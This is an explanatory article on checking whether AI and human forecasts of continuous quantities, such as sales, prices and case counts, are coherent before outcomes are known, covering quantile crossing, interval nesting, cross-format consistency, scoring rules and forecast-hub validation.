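# Checking the coherence of AI forecasts of continuous quantities before the outcome is known

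## What can be tested before the outcome is known

A forecast of a continuous quantity predicts a number, such as a price, a temperature or a count of cases, rather than whether an event will happen. People usually judge such a forecast by waiting for the number and comparing the two. Coherence testing checks part of a forecaster's work before the number is known. The tester asks the forecaster several related questions about the same number and works out whether any single probability distribution could fit all the answers. If none could, at least one answer is wrong.

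AI systems now forecast well enough that people want to rely on them. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in the summer tournament by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. There is less evidence about AI forecasts of numerical quantities. ForecastBench, one of the main benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions. Its maintainers plan to add questions about quantiles in the fall, according to their July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

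Suppose a firm sells in two regions, North and South, and has to decide this month whether to lease a second warehouse. A manager asks a language model to forecast next year's sales, in total, by quarter and by region. The firm will have to decide long before it knows the actual sales. Some of the manager's questions will never have an observable answer. If the firm takes the lease, for example, nobody will observe what sales would have been without it. The manager could instead test the model on past years, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that this is hard without clear information about the training data, since the model may already have seen the answer. A new kind of question may also have no suitable past cases.

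### The forms a forecast takes

F(x) is the probability that next year's sales are at most x million dollars. The function F is the forecast distribution, and each of the usual ways of reporting a numerical forecast describes part of it. The figures below are invented and all come from the same F.

| Form | Example, in millions of dollars | What it fixes about F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 100 | F(100) = 0.5 |
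| Mean | 102 | The probability-weighted average; no single value of F |
| Quantiles | 5%: 82; 25%: 93; 75%: 109; 95%: 128 | F(82) = 0.05, F(93) = 0.25, and so on |
| 90% prediction interval | 82 to 128 | F(128) − F(82) = 0.9 |
| Bins | up to 90: 18%; 90 to 110: 59%; above 110: 23% | F(90) = 0.18, F(110) = 0.77 |
| Full distribution | a formula or curve | F at every x |
| Samples | 97, 121, 88, 104, … | F(x) is roughly the share of samples at or below x |

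A 90% interval determines the value of F at each endpoint only if the request is for a central interval, which leaves 5% of the probability on each side.

The choice between formats is often practical. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US influenza forecasting challenge FluSight asked for probabilities in bins. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles because case numbers varied too much between places and weeks for one set of bins to work. With language models, forecasters can also ask the same question many times and treat the answers as samples. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this with ten runs per question. This method assumes that the scatter between runs represents the model's uncertainty about the world.

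*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) shows that samples of whole future paths (all four quarters of sales drawn together) can be converted into every simpler form of forecast, while the reverse conversion needs extra assumptions. For example, four separate quarterly distributions do not determine the distribution of the annual total. If a bad first quarter makes a bad second quarter more likely, the year is riskier than if the quarters vary independently, and the manager cannot tell from the separate forecasts which is the case.

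In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and reported the true mean each day, an optimist who always answered 5, and a pessimist who always answered 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 versus 0.97). Squared error rewards reporting the mean, but absolute error rewards reporting the median, which in this skewed process was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must either name the summary wanted or disclose the scoring in advance. The same applies to coherence tests, because a model that gives a mean in reply to one vague request and a median in reply to the next may look incoherent only because the requests were vague.

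### Measures that need the outcome

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many questions, the true value should fall at or below the forecaster's 90% quantile about 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of questions on which the true value falls inside the prediction interval, and it can be well below the stated level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models, and the best covered 79.1% of true values with intervals meant to cover 90%. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, so a narrower interval is sharper.

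Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat sharpness as a property of the forecasts only and calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so only sharpness can be measured before the outcome is known. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and one of their simulations shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each period, the simulation draws a number μ, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The quantiles of both match the observed frequencies, but the first forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 wide and the second's is about 4.7.

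Statisticians use proper scoring rules to measure both qualities with one number. A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecast P once the outcome y is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes Q can never lower the expected penalty by reporting something other than Q. Three such rules cover most numerical forecasts.

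The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a reported value q at level τ (0.95 for the 95% quantile), it is

PL(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Take the model's 95% quantile of 128. If sales turn out at 118, the loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If they turn out at 138, the same distance off on the other side, it is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. This 19-to-1 asymmetry makes it optimal to report a value that sales exceed one time in twenty.

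The interval score takes a central interval from l to u at level 1 − α, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% interval:

IS(l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) × 1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u) × 1{y > u}.

The first term is the width, and the other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval. The interval from 82 to 128 scores 46 if sales are 118, and 46 + 20 × 10 = 246 if they are 138. The interval score is the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses multiplied by 2/α, so for a given α both rules rank intervals in the same order.

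For a full distribution there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For any fixed x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score (squared error of a probability) for the yes/no question "will sales be at most x?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all values of x. When the forecast is a set of samples rather than a formula, the CRPS equals the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between samples (counting each sample's zero distance to itself). For samples of 90, 100 and 110 and an outcome of 118, that is 18 − 4.4 = 13.6. Bracher and colleagues use a weighted average of interval scores that approaches the CRPS as the number of equally spaced intervals grows.

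Every one of these formulas contains y. The manager can compute the width of the model's interval today, and nothing else in them.

### Coherence

A set of answers is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them, even if that distribution is a bad one. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. They treat coherence as a property of the model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything it believes. Philosophers disagree about this last point. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that norms of coherent belief apply to only some language models, such as those fine-tuned for truthfulness. The manager doesn't need to settle the question, because contradictory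 sales figures cause problems either way.

The yes/no case shows most plainly how a test of coherence works. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives the Democratic and the Republican party each a 60% probability of winning the 2024 US presidential election. At most one of them can win, so the two probabilities may add up to at most 100%, and they add up to 120%. A bettor could sell two contracts at the forecaster's prices, each paying a dollar if the named party wins. The sale brings in $1.20, and the bettor pays out at most $1, whoever wins. The guaranteed gain is 20 cents on two dollars of stakes, or an arbitrage profit of 0.10 per unit staked. (By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, such a sure gain is available exactly when probabilities are incoherent.)

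In general, a check pairs a logical relation between questions with a numerical relation that the answers must then satisfy. Here the logical relation is "these cannot both happen" and the numerical one is "the probabilities sum to at most 1". A failed check is called a violation, and we can compute its size, here 20 percentage points, without knowing the election result. We can't tell from the violation which answer is off, since the right numbers might be 60 and 40, or 45 and 55. But whatever the right numbers are, at least one of the two answers is off by 10 points or more.

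A model can also be calibrated without being coherent. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues includes two calibrated forecasters, and a model could answer like the first when a question has one wording and like the second when it has another. In a period with μ = 1, it would put the probability of a negative outcome at 16% under the first wording and 50% under the second. Over a long run, both sets of quantiles would match the observed frequencies, but the two forecasts would conflict in nearly every period. A coherence check can detect this before any outcome is known, while an ordinary calibration test would miss it because it looks only at frequencies across many questions.

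### What changes when the answer is a number

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ask for the probability that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and the probability that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The second probability cannot be larger than the first, but forecasting systems that take each question separately commonly break rules of this kind. Both questions are yes/no, but they concern the same number, the margin of victory, and each probability fixes one point of its distribution. A numerical forecast therefore implies a yes/no forecast for every threshold, so every check on probabilities also applies to it.

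The first difficulty is that a continuous quantity has infinitely many possible thresholds, and a tester can ask about only finitely many. Even with four bins for each day's stock return, Andrews and Sarkar had 14 distinct events to ask about for a single day and 256 possible outcomes over four days. Adding events can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it, so finding no incoherence among the events tested doesn't rule it out among others. For example, the sales model might be coherent at 90, 100 and 110 and still give "at most 120" a lower probability than "at most 110".

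Answers in different formats must be converted to a common form before they can be compared. A mean of 102 and a median of 100 can describe the same distribution. The quantiles in the table put half the probability between 93 and 109, so the bin from 90 to 110 must hold at least 50%. The stated 59% is consistent with that, but 45% would have contradicted the quantiles, even though neither answer would look wrong by itself. Differences in units also require conversion. Median growth of 5% agrees with median sales of $100 million only if this year's sales are about $95.2 million, so a tester who uses a different base figure will introduce a violation that isn't in the forecasts.

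The worst problem is that some rules that sound right are false. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) shows that the 95% quantiles for North and South need not add up to the 95% quantile for the firm, even when sales add up exactly in every possible outcome. Suppose sales in each region independently follow a normal distribution with mean $50 million and standard deviation $10 million. Each region's 95% quantile is then $66.4 million, and the unrounded quantiles sum to $132.9 million. The 95% quantile of the total is only $123.3 million, because the two regions seldom both have an exceptionally good year. A test that required the quantiles to add up would therefore fail a flawless forecaster by almost $10 million, although it could correctly require the means to add up.

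### The order of work

The tester therefore starts by choosing only checks that no coherent forecaster could fail, and then questions the model. Andrews and Sarkar ask each question in a separate session, without including the other questions or answers, to mimic different users who share no context. The tester then applies the checks to the answers and measures the size of each violation, so that a violation of half a point counts less than one of thirty.

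Some of the incoherence these checks find is noise. Paleka and colleagues remark that a model is not completely flawed if it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a check as failed only when the violation is at least about as large as giving two rival parties probabilities that total 110%. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that rounding answers to four decimal places can, on its own, produce an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. Repeating each question shows how much of the remaining incoherence comes from variation between runs.

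Any remaining violation needs to be interpreted before the forecasts are corrected, because it may come from the model, an ambiguous question or a false rule. The manager cannot plan a warehouse around two contradictory figures, but Yuan and colleagues warn that simply moving the answers to a nearby coherent set can make them less accurate.

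## Order and nesting within one forecast

The simplest checks compare answers about one quantity in one format. They all follow from the fact that F(x), the probability of a value of at most x, never falls as x rises. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of a stock's opening price with a 10% quantile of 95, a median of 105 and a 90% quantile of 100. The 90% quantile is below the median, which statisticians call quantile crossing. The forecast gives a 90% probability to a price of at most 100 but only 50% to a price of at most 105, even though the second range includes the first. The range between 100 and 105 would therefore need a probability of −40%.

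The size of a crossing depends on the scale. Here it is 5 in price and 40 percentage points in probability. If the 90% quantile had been 104.99, the crossing would still be 40 points in probability but only 0.01 in price, which is too small to change anyone's decision. Both sizes are worth recording.

Nesting is the same rule applied to intervals. Since quantiles cannot fall as the level rises, a central 90% interval (5% to 95%) must contain the central 50% interval (25% to 75%). Other kinds of interval need not nest. In the sales forecast from the warehouse example, 0 to 100 is a valid 50% interval, since sales cannot be negative, but it does not lie inside the 90% interval from 82 to 128. If the request didn't specify central intervals, the tester can require only that the overlap contain at least 40% of the probability, since at most 10% lies outside the 90% interval.

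The probability of exceeding a threshold cannot rise as the threshold rises, as in the example of the candidate's winning margin. In every format, comparing neighbouring entries is enough, so a list of 23 quantiles needs 22 comparisons.

The quantity itself sets the range limits. A count cannot be negative and a share cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast cannot validly place any quantile, sample or probability outside those limits. Forecasts often violate them because of the curve the forecaster uses to fill in a distribution. Suppose a model forecasts the number of cases of a disease as a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. That distribution puts 23% of the probability below zero. A count can have that mean and standard deviation, but it cannot follow a normal distribution with them.

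If a list of quantiles is in order and within range, there is nothing more to check, because one can always draw a rising F through the points and so some distribution fits the list. This test is easy to pass. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave medians about seven million times too high when it forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Such a forecast still passes if its quantiles are in order and within range.

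### Limits on the mean

A stated mean makes further checks possible. The mean μ and the median m of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation σ:

|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The first inequality holds because taking absolute values stops positive and negative differences from cancelling in the average. The second holds because the median minimises the expected absolute error, and the third because the average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares. If the sales model gives a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 12, its mean must lie between 88 and 112. Other quantiles have wider limits, which follow from Cantelli's inequality. For example, the 95% quantile can lie anywhere from 0.23 standard deviations below the mean to 4.36 above it.

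The quantiles also limit the mean without any standard deviation. The mean is the average of the quantiles over all levels, and between two stated levels the quantile must stay between the two stated values. The lowest possible mean therefore puts each slice of probability at the bottom of its range. For the sales forecast (5%: 82; 25%: 93; 50%: 100; 75%: 109; 95%: 128) and a minimum of zero, it is

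0.05 × 0 + 0.20 × 82 + 0.25 × 93 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 109 + 0.05 × 128 = 92.85.

The mean is highest when every slice is at the top of its range, which gives 100.55 + 0.05b, where b is the largest possible value of sales. If the firm cannot supply more than $200 million of goods, the mean can be at most 110.55. The stated mean of 102 passes, while a mean of 90 would fail whatever b is. If sales have no maximum, the mean has no upper limit either, and a mean of 130 would only require the highest 5% of outcomes to average at least $589 million.

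### Coherent but implausible

A forecast like that last one is coherent, but few managers would believe it. Intervals can have the same problem. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 80 to 120 and a 99% interval of 79 to 121. They pass the nesting check because the second contains the first. But the 90% interval spreads its probability over 40 units, or 2.25% per unit. The 99% interval adds one unit on each side, and those 2 units hold another 9%, or 4.5% per unit. The model has put twice as much probability per unit just outside its 90% interval as on average inside it.

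A distribution with a single peak cannot have this shape. It cannot dip between two points and rise again, so every unit between 80 and 120 would have to hold at least 4.5% of the probability, which adds up to 180%. A distribution with two peaks could fit, and would be sensible for some quantities. For example, if an exchange halts trading when a price moves by about 20 in a day, closing prices may well cluster near the two limits. Annual sales have no such limits, so it is more likely that the model moved each end of its interval by one when asked for a higher level.

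A quick way to spot such cases is to divide the width of one interval by the width of another. These are the ratios for some standard distributions:

| Distribution | 90% width ÷ 50% width | 99% width ÷ 90% width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform (flat between two limits) | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| Normal | 2.44 | 1.57 |
| Double exponential | 3.32 | 2.00 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm has standard deviation 1) | 3.43 | 2.62 |

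The suspicious pair above has a ratio of 1.05, which is below even the uniform distribution's 1.10, the lowest possible for a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The sales forecast has a 90% interval 46 wide and a 50% interval 16 wide, a ratio of 2.9, which suggests somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution has. Departures from the normal distribution's ratios of 2.44 and 1.57 are a reason to look at the forecast again, but they should not be counted as violations. Ratios close to 1 deserve the most suspicion, because FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions, found that language models' coverage barely rises with the confidence level requested.

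### Why quantiles cross

Quantiles usually cross because the forecaster estimated them separately. In quantile regression, a statistician fits one equation per level by minimising that level's pinball loss, with no constraint linking the equations. Suppose the fitted median of sales is 40 + 0.6a, where a is advertising spending, and the fitted 75% quantile is 60 + 0.4a. The lines meet at a = 100, and above that the median exceeds the 75% quantile. At a = 120, for example, the median is 112 and the 75% quantile is 108. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but the crossing matters only if someone needs a forecast beyond it.

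Crossing rates vary widely. According to *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025), when the spread of the data varies, fitting many quantiles separately can put at least one neighbouring pair out of order in more than 80% of observations. In simulations for *Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection* (2023), a standard method crossed more as the number of predictors grew. Training a single neural network on all levels doesn't necessarily prevent crossing. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) found that such a network crossed at least two of its 99 quantiles on 37.9% of the test points in one simulation. Some newer networks cross much less often. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tables of data, predicts 999 quantiles and rarely crosses them. In *MIST* (2025), a network that estimates the statistical dependence between variables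 broke the order on just over 1% of points, all with true values close to zero. The quantiles are probably close together there, so a small error can reverse them.

Crossing can also develop over time. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a case in which a forecaster adjusts its median and its 75% quantile separately after each outcome, starting with both at zero. If the outcome was above a quantile, the usual rule raises that quantile by the step size times its level. Otherwise, it lowers the quantile by the step size times one minus the level. With a step size of 4, an outcome above both forecasts moves the median to 2 and the 75% quantile to 3. If the next outcome falls between them, the median rises to 4 and the 75% quantile drops to 2, so the two cross even though each adjustment was reasonable by itself.

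Like a statistician who fits a separate equation for each quantile, a language model that answers about each level in a separate session can produce quantiles that cross, and its answers also vary from run to run. Suppose its answers vary independently around 121 for the 90% quantile and 128 for the 95% quantile, each with a standard deviation of 5. They will cross about 16% of the time, even though the centres are in the right order. For the 75% and 95% quantiles, centred on 109 and 128, the figure is 0.4%. A crossing rate therefore means little without the list of levels, and a rate for 99 levels is not comparable with a rate for five. If the model instead writes all the quantiles in one reply, it can refer to the earlier numbers, so an orderly list may show only that it can put numbers in order.

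Researchers also train language models to output quantiles directly. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) does this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and notes that nothing guarantees the quantiles will be in order. Sorting them reduced the average percentage error on Airbnb listings from 26.55 to 26.35. Since sorting leaves an ordered forecast unchanged, quantiles must have crossed in some of the raw forecasts, but the small gain suggests that the crossings were few or slight. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) read quantiles from the internal states of Llama-2-7B. They trained a separate output for each of seven quantile levels, using 100 answers sampled from the model for each series. Quantiles calculated from a single set of samples cannot cross, but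 separately trained outputs can, so a crossing here could come from those outputs and not from the model's own answers.

### How often prompted models cross

A search of the literature found no measured crossing rate for language models that state quantiles in reply to a prompt. One could be computed from data like that of Merrill and colleagues, who collected five quantiles per question from 29 models and excluded three others because too many of their answers were unreadable. Anyone doing so would need to check that the software reading the answers had not also discarded crossed ones as unreadable. Qin and Andriushchenko write that prediction intervals require a model to be consistent across confidence levels, among other things, but the coverage figures they highlight are for 90% intervals, and detecting a nesting failure requires intervals at more than one level.

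The nearest evidence concerns yes/no questions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave five models 50 items that tested whether they rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The models did so in 0% to 10% of cases. Another 96 items varied the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the probability moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. The first result is the better guide to crossing, because "sales above 110" is a special case of "sales above 100", just as "A and B" is a special case of A. The items in the second test describe different situations, so a model that gives a lower probability when the evidence is stronger has judged badly but has not strictly contradicted itself.

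### Automatic screening at forecast hubs

Epidemiologists have made order and range checks routine. A forecast hub collects many teams' forecasts of the same quantities in a common format. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the US hub had gathered over 92 million predictions in more than 6,600 files by May 2022. The hub tested each new file automatically. Its rules, listed in *Forecast Checks*, require that values are not negative, do not fall as the quantile level rises, and are smaller than the location's population. Because the hub accepted only files that passed, we can't tell from its archive how often the teams' models originally produced crossed quantiles.

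Hubverse provides shared software for running such hubs. The checks in its *Validate the contents of a submitted model data file* test whether quantiles and cumulative probabilities are in order and whether bin probabilities sum to 1, and they return a table of the rows that fail. *Model output*, another documentation page, separates simple limits, such as "a non-negative integer", from rules that need outside information, such as the population of each location. It also allows a tolerance when bin probabilities are added up, so three bins at 33% each don't fail because of rounding.

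The hubs' order rule rightly permits ties. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found forecasts of zero deaths at both the 5% and the 25% quantile, which is reasonable for a small state in a quiet week. Its scoring method needed strictly rising quantiles, so the researchers added tiny amounts such as 0.001 to separate them. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a stricter rule, and its software for AI forecasters rejected a forecast because it repeated 0% at several levels. On a question about how many nations had joined a treaty, where the answer was obviously 12, the same software turned a forecast of 12 at every level into one that put the probability on 11. A truly continuous quantity has no exact ties, but rounding can create them, so a tester should count a violation only when a value falls as the quantile level rises.

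KITmetricslab's *Checking your submission using Python or R* (2020), written for the German COVID-19 hub, lists two checks that link different quantities. The quantiles of cumulative deaths must not fall from one week to the next, and they must not be lower than the quantiles of new deaths for the same week. Both rules are valid for quantiles, unlike the rule that regional quantiles must add up to the firm's quantiles. If one number is at least as large as another in every possible outcome, each of its quantiles is at least as large too.

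## Agreement between different ways of asking

A forecaster's quantiles can be in the correct order and still contradict its answer to a question in another format. In the warehouse example, the 75% quantile of next year's sales is $109 million. If the manager starts a new session and asks how likely sales are to exceed $109 million, the answer must be 25%, because both questions concern the same point of the forecast distribution. An answer of 40% would be a violation of 15 percentage points, and a bettor could profit from the difference between the two probabilities.

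The manager will often ask about a threshold that is not one of the stated quantiles, and then the check gives only a range. The probability of exceeding $105 million must lie between 25% and 50%, since 105 is between the median of 100 and the 75% quantile of 109. The bin from 90 to 110 could hold anywhere from 50% to 90%, because neither edge is a stated quantile, so few answers would fail. The check is much stricter if the manager puts the edges at the stated quantiles. Bins with edges at 82, 93, 100, 109 and 128 must hold exactly 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%.

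Coherence requires these equalities only when the quantity is continuous. A forecaster who is certain that a treaty has 12 members can coherently give 12 as the 75% quantile and a 0% probability of more than 12. For counts, the probability of exceeding the 75% quantile must be at most 25%, and the probability of reaching or exceeding it must be at least 25%.

### Dates and deadlines

The answer to a "when" question is a quantile of a date, and the answer to a question with a deadline is a value of F. If a model's median date for the firm's sales to pass $150 million is the end of 2031, it must also give a 50% probability that they pass that level by then.

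The event may never happen, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that sales ever pass $150 million and, if they do, a 50% chance that they do so by the end of 2031. The probability that sales pass $150 million by then is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A tester who treats that date as the unconditional median will expect 50% and wrongly record a violation of 20 percentage points. It is safer to ask for the date by which the probability of the event reaches 50%, and to accept "never" as an answer.

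A large survey of human experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), includes a test of this kind. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

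The survey gave each respondent only one of the two wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves, but it assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups' medians can be compared. If half of a group put their 50% date within 20 years and are coherent, they would also give a probability of at least 50% for 20 years, so the group's median probability for 20 years cannot be below 50%. (This doesn't hold for average dates, because a few enormous answers dominate them.) The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, fail this check without any curve fitting. The median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away, but the median probability for 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. A tester can apply the same rule to a language model by running each wording many times and comparing the medians.

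The survey also contains a bigger gap, but it is weaker evidence of incoherence. Respondents put the 50% date for automating every task at 2047 and for automating every occupation at 2116, although automating every task seems to include automating every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues point out that only the task question included the assumption of no major disruption to science, and that the occupation question came after several about particular jobs. The 69-year gap may therefore reflect these differences as well as the difference in format.

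### Splitting a range into more bins

When a question uses bins, the tester chooses the edges, and that choice can change the answer. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) show that people's probabilities are biased toward equal shares for all the listed events, which they call partition dependence. Splitting a range into more bins therefore raises the total probability people give it. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each of n bins a probability of 1/n and then adjust too little for what they know.

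Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe the designs in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. Business students divided probability among four ranges for the year-end level of each of two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index. One set of ranges had three up to 4,000 and one above it, and the other had one up to 4,000 and three above it. The last digit of each student's phone number decided which index went with which set, so the ranges gave no information about the index. In another experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this sort of judgment professionally, forecast the society's membership five years ahead using five ranges. The figures below are medians.

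| Quantity | Range | Probability as a single bin | Probability as several bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jakarta index | Up to 4,000 | 25% (1 bin of 4) | 75% (3 bins of 4) |
| NASDAQ | Up to 4,000 | 25% (1 bin of 4) | 50% (3 bins of 4) |
| Society membership | Above 1,000 | 12% (1 bin of 5) | 27% (4 bins of 5) |

The students' median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ. For Jakarta, the median answer was exactly what equal shares would give.

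Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such answers as a mixture of the person's belief and an equal share for every bin. For a range that takes up k of n bins, this can be written as

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × k/n,

where λ is the weight on equal shares. The two medians for each quantity give a rough estimate of λ. For the society's membership, moving from one bin of five to four raised k/n by 60 points and the answer by 15, so λ is 0.25 and the underlying belief is about 9%. The same sum gives a λ of 0.5 for the NASDAQ. For Jakarta it gives 1, which leaves no weight on any belief.

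A yes/no question works like a pair of bins, so this bias can make a forecaster fail a cross-format check. Suppose a forecaster with a λ of 0.25 believes there is a 5% chance of sales above $128 million. It will answer a yes/no question about that range with 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 16%. If the same range is one of six bins, it will answer about 8%, even though its belief hasn't changed.

Wording alone can also change the number of options people have in mind. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that students gave a median probability of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and 15% when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Making several business schools separate options raised their combined probability, but naming them all inside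 one option ("Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg…") did not.

All of this evidence comes from people, but a tester can run the stock-index experiment on a language model almost unchanged. Instead of using the phone number, the tester can tell the model that the ranges were picked at random, since it could otherwise reasonably take ranges that run up to 16,000 as a hint. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes a pull toward previous responses in its model of experts' answers, which is one reason to ask in separate sessions.

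### Producing an interval and judging one

A forecaster who gives 82 to 128 as a 90% interval for next year's sales should also answer 90% when someone else proposes that range and asks for its probability, but people often don't. In work by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people produced 90% intervals and later gave them a much lower chance of being right, such as 50%. In *Subjective probability intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in two experiments that people were overconfident when they produced intervals but hardly at all when they judged the probability of the same intervals.

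Two ways of producing an interval can disagree. An 80% central interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so it should make no difference whether people give a range or give each end separately. But Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that overconfidence varied greatly with the method, and that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. In an essay on overconfidence, Mandelkern and a co-author cite a comparison in which 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a range, and 57% of the time when they gave two separate bounds. According to Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence interval construction and judgment accuracy*, Soll and Klayman explain the difference by suggesting that producing two estimates makes people draw on more evidence.

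*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) explains the gap between producing a range and judging one by supposing that people accurately describe the cases they remember but treat them as the whole population. Suppose a manager remembers the sales of four comparable firms and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. With four random cases, that range will contain on average only 3/5 of all such firms, so it is far too narrow for a 90% interval. If someone else proposes a range, the manager can count how many of the four fall inside it. That share is a noisy estimate of the share of all such firms inside the range, but not systematically too high or too low.

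A tester can measure the gap between producing and judging intervals without waiting for the outcome. In people, this gap points to the same fault that low coverage would reveal later. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran had people assign probabilities to bins covering the whole range of possible values, and the resulting intervals had higher coverage than ordinary 90% intervals. Partition dependence may be part of the reason, since the tendency to spread probability evenly across bins moves some of it into the outer ones. If so, one bias is partly cancelling another, and adding more outer bins could make the intervals too wide.

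### Point forecasts against histograms

Economists have applied a similar check to professional forecasters for years, because some surveys ask for both a single number and a histogram (a set of bins with probabilities). Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for next year's economic growth:

| Growth | Probability | Probability × lower edge | Probability × upper edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
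| 1% to 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2% to 3% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3% to 4% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | 2.1 | 3.1 |

As with quantiles, moving all the probability in each bin to its lower edge gives the lowest possible mean, 2.1%, and moving it to the upper edge gives the highest, 3.1%. The median must lie between 2% and 3%, because the cumulative probability rises from 20% to 70% between those values. A point forecast of 2.6% could be either the mean or the median, 3.05% could be only the mean, and 3.4% could be neither.

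When bins have equal width, the range for the mean is one bin wide, so wide bins weaken the test. For an open-ended bin such as "6% or more", the tester has to assume an endpoint. *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* (Clements, 2012) treats that bin as running from 6% to 6.9%.

*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares forecasters' point predictions with their probability distributions in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The inconsistent ones tended to be more optimistic than the distribution, with higher growth and lower inflation. Clements notes a broadly similar pattern in surveys run by the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. Random errors would go in both directions,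 so the optimistic tilt suggests that something about how the forecast is requested changes the answer.

Clements cites a survey of another panel of professional forecasters in which 51% named judgment as their most important technique, 28% named econometric models and 21% named time-series analysis. Few of them seem to compute one distribution and read both answers from it.

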